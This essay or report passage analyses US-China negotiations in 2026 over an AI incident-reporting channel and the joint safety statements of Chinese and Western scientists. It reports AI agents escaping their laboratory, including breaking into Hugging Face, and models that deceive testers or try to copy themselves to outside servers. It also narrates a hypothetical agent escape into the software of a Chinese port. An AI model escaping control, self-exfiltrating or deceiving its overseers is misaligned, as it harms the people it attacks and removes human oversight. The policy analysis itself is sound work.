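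No written statement contained that understanding. The three presidents did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence dates from the Cold War and all three governments had accepted it before, so the comparison is a little unfair to the AI talks. Still, the leaders were willing to sign a common text that day, and it did not mention AI.

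### Whether the dialogue met

Bessent had said that the new AI dialogue would go forward in Shenzhen. On 17 November, the day before the summit opened, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Neither the NPR report on the trip's results nor the Global Times account of the presidents' meeting mentions a session of the dialogue with delegations or an agreed text. The public evidence therefore points to three conversations about AI in the autumn, one between trade negotiators in New York and two between the presidents, in Washington and Shenzhen, but doesn't establish that the dialogue named in September has met separately.

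The Board of Trade, which also came out of the presidents' May meeting, moved faster. It deals with tariffs and other trade disputes. It held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture is due to follow, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments can evidently get an institution running in six months when they want to. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, said that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results there could build trust.

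Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Reports of the plan don't mention any AI business for the meeting. The two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so tariffs are likely to take up much of the presidents' time. The meeting could realistically produce an agreed definition of an incident, or the names of the offices at each end of the channel.

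### What an incident channel needs

The channel cannot work unless each government hears about incidents in its own country, so Triolo's first requirement is that both governments make large AI companies report them. But companies can report only the incidents they know about, and in July the victim knew before OpenAI did. Companies would also have to monitor their agents well enough to notice an escape.

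The governments then need to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in a report carried by The Straits Times whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, which would mean earlier and many more warnings. If the threshold were very low, officials might receive so many reports of minor escapes that they stopped reading them carefully.

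The channel needs competent people to answer it, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident that touches nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff also need access to them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva talks a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president and attributes this mainly to who staffed it. A channel that depends on Bessent and He Lifeng could disappear in the same way when either leaves office.

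The last requirement is protecting sensitive information. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how the two sides do this. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### An agent in the port of Ningbo

Suppose an AI agent under test at a laboratory in California gets onto the internet, takes over some rented servers and breaks into the software that schedules cranes at Ningbo, a large port south of Shanghai. Nobody chose the port as a target, but its software had a weakness that the agent could use.

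A night engineer at the laboratory notices the traffic. If the law requires the company to report the escape, a federal office hears about it within the hour; otherwise the company's lawyers might spend the weekend deciding how much to admit. The cranes are still moving, so under Chan's threshold of serious harm the office has nothing to report to Beijing yet. Under Triolo's threshold of unauthorised access, it calls at once. Triolo's threshold is better here, because the warning is most convincing if it arrives before the Chinese have found the intruder themselves.

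The person who answers in Beijing has to understand what the caller means, reach the port's engineers on a Saturday and persuade the Ministry of State Security. Persuading the ministry may be harder than reaching the engineers, because it might already have found an American intruder in a port that China would need in a war over Taiwan, and suspect that Washington was practising for that war. If the call went to the trade officials who negotiated the channel, they would lose hours looking for the right colleague.

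The ministry will believe the Americans only if they offer something it can check. They could offer to shut down the rented servers and send the addresses, so that Chinese engineers could confirm the source and block it. Explaining the weakness in the port's software would help more, but American intelligence might want to keep that weakness for itself, and American ports might have the same one. China, in turn, would have to admit that the agent had got in, which would tell its rival that the software was vulnerable. The server addresses are probably enough for the first day.

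If all of this works, the port is back to normal by Sunday evening and few people ever hear about it. If the engineer does not notice the traffic, no warning goes out. Beijing could still use the line to ask what was happening before accusing anyone. To give a useful answer, Washington would have to find out quickly which company was running which agents, and it would need powers over its own laboratories to do that. EconoTimes points out that the public statements don't specify what a government should do when it receives an alert. That might matter most in Ningbo, because a ministry with no agreed procedure might treat the warning as a trick.

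### How much more is possible

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Kennedy forecast that few if any guardrails would suit both presidents. That forecast is now partly out of date, because the governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel within ten days. His explanation has held up better, since neither president has accepted a limit on what his country may build, and Trump's guardrails have no published content. Chan is more hopeful than McGuire or Kennedy about what worries Beijing, but still considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

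The hopeful reading also starts from low expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest step is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, likewise sees a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents as an important starting point. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker involved in expert talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University says the talks are based on mutual interest, without mutual trust. On this view, if officials reported accidents to each other for a few years, they would develop shared definitions and some confidence in each other's messages, both of which a more ambitious agreement would need.

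McGuire grants that dialogue could help each government understand the dangers and build some confidence, so the two readings differ mainly over what dialogue would lead to. The recent record favours him. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons followed Geneva, but the channel then lapsed and the two governments started again almost from nothing. Reporting accidents also removes some of the risk of racing without slowing the race, which may be why both governments can accept it. The hopeful reading becomes stronger if the channel handles real incidents, because each government would then have evidence about whether the other tells the truth.

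### Four questions about the agreements

The channel could cover AI acting on its own, as in the likely triggers VOA's experts describe. But the published texts do not define an incident, so it might equally cover attacks in which people use AI. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control are ambiguous in the same way, while Trump's "too super" seems to refer to the technology itself.

The incident channel implies that some accidents would harm both countries, since governments would not need a direct line for an accident that hurt only the country that built the system. Misattribution would harm both countries, whichever one built the agent, and the two governments have now accepted this in practice. They have not said that a system nobody can stop would also harm both.

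Nobody at the three meetings came close to denying that winning the AI race protects the winner. Trump repeated that claim a day after he saw Xi, and the US tightened chip restrictions the same week.

Agreeing to talk required little sacrifice from either president. Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September and later gave up some of that position, but he did so soon after his party's losses in the midterm elections and may have had voters in mind. Requiring companies by law to report their failures, and then telling the rival country about them, would be a real sacrifice.

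The threshold the governments choose for reporting incidents will also help to show what they fear. If they worry only about misunderstanding, they need to report only agents that reach the other country's computers. Governments worried about losing control of AI would also want to hear about failures that never left the laboratory, such as a model that was caught trying to copy itself to outside servers. The other country could not mistake such a failure for an attack, so the only reason to share it would be to help both sides learn how such systems get out.

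## Joint statements by scientists and whether leaders listen

In October 2023, three years before Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, scientists from the United States, China and several other countries signed a warning that future AI systems might "escape human control altogether". They thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. No text accepted by both the US and Chinese governments gives so strong a warning, although the Bletchley Declaration, issued shortly afterwards, mentions problems of control.

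Experts agree when they describe a danger in the same way, but agreement between leaders also requires each to believe the description, know that the other believes it, and accept sacrifices because of it. For that to happen, each leader has to hear the warning from someone he trusts and believe it even if other advisers tell him the danger is remote. He also has to think that the rival's scientists are sincere, that the rival's leader listens to them, and that the measures the scientists want are worth the sacrifices.

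Scientists have least influence over what a country would lose by holding back while its rival races. Leaders, unlike the scientists who sign statements, have to decide what to do if the rival government refuses to cooperate. In the game described earlier, a leader who fully accepted the scientists' account of the danger would still race if he expected his rival to race, so the warning has to persuade both governments.

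Geoffrey Hinton, a Canada-based computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has suggested a way for countries to share AI safety research without helping a rival to win the race. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that AI agents would seek more control in order to reach the goals people set them, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported that he thought all countries wanted to prevent an AI takeover. He proposed that their safety institutes jointly study how to make AI benevolent, and keep this separate from work on making it more intelligent. The proposal depends on the two kinds of research being separable, which Bucknall and colleagues doubt.

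### Five statements

The October 2023 warning came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that Fynn Heide runs, organises the meetings with different partners each time.

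| Meeting | What the signatories wrote about loss of control | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Future systems may escape human control | Registration of powerful models, shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power or deceive its makers | A ban on developing such systems, and on those that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
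| Venice, September 2024 | Losing control could be catastrophic | Agreements on emergencies, proof that a system will not cross the red lines, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing systems can already undermine their makers' controls, and tend to | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body |
| London, April 2026 | A danger for later | Tests and delayed release for models with dangerous hacking abilities, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

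Russell's research group, CHAI, was one of the first meeting's partners, and its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to track large data centres and AI incidents, and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. They called AI safety "a global public good" in English and, more vaguely, the world's common interest in Chinese.

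The Beijing red lines are the most specific demands in the series. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes one of them, that no AI should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Six months later in Venice, where the Berggruen Institute was a host, the scientists turned to enforcement. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the institute's magazine Noema, describes their proposal that countries should allow AI products into their markets only if the makers comply with global standards. Developers would have to convince their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. The proposal would require real sacrifices from leaders in both countries, and neither government has adopted it.

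Earlier statements had warned about what AI systems might do in the future, but the signatories in Shanghai cited growing evidence that AI systems were already deceiving the people testing them. After OpenAI's agents escaped a year later, a leader who had dismissed the Shanghai statement as speculation would have had reason to reconsider it.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Four of the 19 at Ditchley held posts in China: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Five were professors at American universities. At the next meeting, in Beijing, 13 of the 24 signatories worked in China, including the head of the start-up Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. At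 most four were professors at American universities, and nobody signed from an American company that builds AI. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of such a company to sign at the next two meetings. Many of the best-known Western signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, work in Canada or Britain. The statements are therefore better evidence of agreement between Chinese and Western scientists than between Chinese and American ones, and Washington may find warnings from scientists in other countries easier to ignore.

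The statement from the April 2026 London meeting, held at the Royal Society, comes closest in wording to describing a shared danger. Its signatories asked states to recognise "the common threat", by which they meant the spread of AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks and misuse biology. The English text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) predicts that groups with minimal capacity, such as criminals and lone individuals, will have some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. It mentions loss of control once, near the end, among the broader risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

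Scientists who began by warning about runaway AI used the words "common threat" for misuse. They may have judged that misuse was more urgent, or that governments would act on it sooner. If the choice was tactical, it was a good one, since Bessent named the same danger in Beijing a month later. An agreement on misuse could leave the race almost unchanged, but the London demands would slow it slightly, because the signatories want a legal compact that would delay the release of some models, especially those with open weights. They also want the United States and China to develop their own ways to test for dangerous abilities. A laboratory that can test whether a model helps hackers could learn to test whether it tries to escape.

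A separate group of experts had reached a similar position on biology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, it held talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) in Beijing in November 2025. The resulting *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* reports "significant agreement" on the biological risks facing both countries and makes misuse by non-state groups the shared priority.

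### Advisers to Chinese leaders

Scientists have better access to power in China than in the United States. Sheehan explains that company executives dominate American debates about AI policy, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies. It is much harder to show that a particular warning reached Xi or changed his mind.

Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, seems to provide the clearest link between scientists' warnings and China's leaders. He lectured at the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI as capable as humans might improve itself until it far surpassed them, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Because the lecture came before the paper, it isn't evidence that the Politburo heard this argument. By July 2024 Gao was telling the World AI Conference that human-level AI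 was a distant possibility. The lecturer at the Politburo's next session on AI, in April 2025, was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who had signed none of the three IDAIS statements published by then.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy who advises China's cabinet, offers better evidence. He chaired the expert committee whose principle of human control later reappeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, so the idea's path to the top leadership is well documented. Whether the leaders share his fear can only be inferred, because officials drafting an international initiative may borrow a phrase without sharing the worry behind it. Xue himself seems sincerely worried. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and he and Yao wrote a *Science* article with Hinton and Bengio that warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI.

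Yao has been blunter than any Chinese official. At the 2024 World AI Conference he said of AI, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, but the letter is not evidence that Xi has thought about his warnings. Zeng Yi, who sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, has warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. His seat gives him access to officials, but it doesn't show that they accept his warning.

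Scientists also met senior Chinese officials after the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. The organisers, who do not name the officials, say those in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. The officials would probably have done so out of politeness, whatever they thought.

The effect on companies is easier to see. Two months after Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the international safety commitments for AI developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version issued by an industry alliance that takes guidance from the industry ministry. This sequence suggests that the international discussion influenced what Chinese companies were willing to promise, although their own government may have influenced them more.

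### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 several of these advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its leaders call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and research groups within the industry ministry, and that its main job is to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English. It appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, while the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

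The association's exact connection to the government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who has signed three IDAIS statements, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department gave that support. They think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, while the association's experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. If both are true, the experts may have won official support by offering the government something else it wanted.

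The association presents itself differently in English and Chinese. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Its English launch document proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version proposes only early warning of such systems, without the thresholds that would commit anyone to a measurement.

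Singer and colleagues also suggest that Chinese leaders may worry more about accidents in Chinese laboratories than about American products, which the country's internet controls keep away from most citizens. If so, the scientists may have persuaded their leaders that AI is dangerous without persuading them that the danger is shared. But an American chatbot is much easier to block than an American agent like those that broke into Hugging Face.

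Even a fully staffed association would have trouble working with Americans, because the United States had put one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy, on an export blacklist. The US government also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025, although the institute kept many of its functions.

### Testimony, briefings and laboratory staff in Washington

Scientists reach politicians more publicly in the United States. In July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Two years later the two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced AI systems. Nobody has shown that the testimony caused the bill, but the link is more plausible than most because the senators who wrote the bill had heard the testimony.

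On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel of Chinese and American scientists at the Capitol. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Xue and Zeng joined online. The other panelists were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who runs the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal. According to Tsinghua University's summary, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four thought it plausible that advanced AI would become uncontrollable if governments did nothing. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from the two countries could work together on safety technology and risk monitoring. He said the real contest was not between countries but over who could build the most capable and safest AI.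 However, the race is dangerous because a country can gain by putting capability ahead of safety.

Bessent criticised Sanders for including Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Two weeks later Bessent was in Beijing discussing AI himself. In September Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties by Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risks, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Senators can ask franker questions in private, but the public doesn't learn what they conclude.

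The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 tried to reach politicians through public opinion. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be "done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it (The Decoder, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*). Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to a Democratic president (Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*), and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist (The Daily Beast, *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*). The American signatories therefore came from both sides of US politics, but Rice and Bannon had left government and gave up nothing by signing.

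In September 2026, warnings from current and former AI laboratory staff drew responses from the US and Chinese governments. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believed it might kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. China's foreign ministry was more receptive. Asked about the American warnings, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His words closely followed Xi's Shanghai speech, so they show the official position but are not evidence that the Americans had persuaded anybody.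 He then recommended that the United Nations take the main role, as Chinese officials usually do.

The scientists who seem to have influenced Washington most did so by building the models whose hacking ability alarmed officials in 2026, not by issuing a statement. But a demonstration of hacking ability is weak evidence of whether an AI might escape its makers' control.

### Three Americans in China

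In April 2026, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren visited Shanghai and Beijing for a track two dialogue, in which experts talk to their counterparts abroad without speaking for their governments. Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff. Beall had been the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, and had testified at the House hearing where Jill Tokuda asked about loss of control. Elmgren, a China specialist, co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA.

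They devoted the trip to loss of control. They spoke at a forum at Fudan University in Shanghai and another in Beijing, and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how engineers might supervise systems too complex for people to check alone, by monitoring them in layers, studying their internal workings and using other AI systems to watch them. Kelly presented a method for detecting a loss of control early, which his colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology had adapted from how intelligence agencies look for warning signs of an attack.

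The three Americans reported that they had found a basis for structured dialogue between the countries, but not what any Chinese participant had said to support that. Their published account describes their own argument at length, and a reader can't tell from it whether the Chinese officials feared runaway AI, preferred to discuss chip controls, or were just being hospitable. They may have left out the Chinese remarks because people speak more freely in private meetings if nobody will quote them. The three also favour engagement and were writing in the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, so they had a reason to be encouraging. The two presidents agreed on an AI dialogue days later, but American officials had already put AI on the agenda.

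According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials want talks because, they argue, discussing safety would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. This reason does not depend on shared danger. Chinese security officials can read the argument too, and may respond by keeping their best-informed scientists at home.

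### Who signs, and who may

The IDAIS statements can't show how common the fear of extreme AI risk is among scientists in either country, because organisers of such statements invite people who worry about it. If a country had 1,000 senior AI scientists and the organisers wanted 15 signatures, they could fill the same list whether 30 or 600 of those scientists were worried.

The evidence is also less varied than it appears, because it repeatedly involves the same few people. Tegmark signed the Ditchley statement, runs the institute behind the superintelligence statement and sat on Sanders's panel. Xue signed the statements, appeared on the same panel and helped to found CnAISDA. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum signed two IDAIS statements and also led the studies of where Chinese and American concerns overlap.

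Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that the wider Chinese AI world is much calmer. He writes that founders of Chinese AI companies don't warn about extinction as Sam Altman of OpenAI once did, because they think AI that can rapidly improve itself is still a long way off. Zhipu's chief executive is a partial exception, since he signed red lines meant to prevent existential catastrophe, but his signature alone doesn't show that the concern is widespread.

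Joint statements attract scientists who are already worried, but this selection bias matters less if the aim is to influence leaders. Xi doesn't base his views on a survey of computer scientists, and the few who are worried include China's most honoured computer scientist and an adviser to its cabinet. The bias is more damaging in Washington, because a sceptical official can find an equally distinguished American who thinks the danger is imaginary.

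The other objection is that Chinese scientists may say only what their government allows. Critics in Washington raised it before the Sanders panel. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* noted that Xue teaches at a university funded by the Party and chairs a committee backed by the science ministry. Some signatories of the Shanghai statement work at a research institute under the industry ministry. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting as a host, but the published list of signatories includes two of his researchers and not him. He may have had an ordinary reason for not signing, but directors of state laboratories have to consider what a signature implies.

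Official permission to speak does not mean that the state dictates what Chinese scientists say, though. Yao was not repeating an official line when he said that AI might eliminate humanity, because no Chinese leader has said so. Chinese scientists also contradict one another in public, as Gao and Yao did at the same conference in 2024. In February 2025 Fu Ying defended official policy on open models, which matter a great deal to Chinese industry, against Bengio. She argued that outsiders can find problems more easily in models that anyone can inspect. Fourteen months later Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which says that open releases are irreversible and that governments should delay the dangerous ones. Three months after that, in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source.

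The Chinese government could have stopped eminent professors from signing if it thought talk of runaway AI was an American trick to slow China down, but it let the meetings take place in Beijing and Shanghai, and officials met the participants. This suggests that officials find the warnings acceptable or useful, which is well short of believing them.

### What the Pugwash scientists achieved

The signatories of the 2024 Beijing statement took encouragement from the Cold War, because they believed scientists and governments had together "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 were less proud of that history, and wrote "We failed" in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) about the world's chance to avoid permanent fear when nuclear weapons were new.

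The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought American and Soviet scientists together. Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to attend. In the early 1960s the two governments were trying to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic instruments in each country. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three such stations in a letter to John F. Kennedy. The scientists' idea had reached both leaders in about three months. But the leaders still disagreed over how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

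Scientists' arguments can take years to change a government's position. In 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued at a Pugwash conference in India that missile defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. They did not convince the Soviet participants, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when the US defence secretary put it to him in 1967. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

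The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists a good deal of credit for this. Moscow also had other reasons, because its own defences worked poorly and the Americans were starting to build theirs. But the episode shows that scientists who could not criticise their government in public could still press a foreign argument on it in private. Yao and Xue may be doing the same, and outsiders would probably not learn of it for years.

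The hardest part of the case about AI is persuading a leader that getting ahead would not protect him, and the argument about missile defence was similar. The Pugwash scientists could point to Hiroshima when they described what would happen if a shield failed. Scientists who warn about runaway AI can point only to laboratory tests and a few break-ins that engineers cleaned up. The leaders they need to convince also have less time than the eight years between the conference in India and the treaty.
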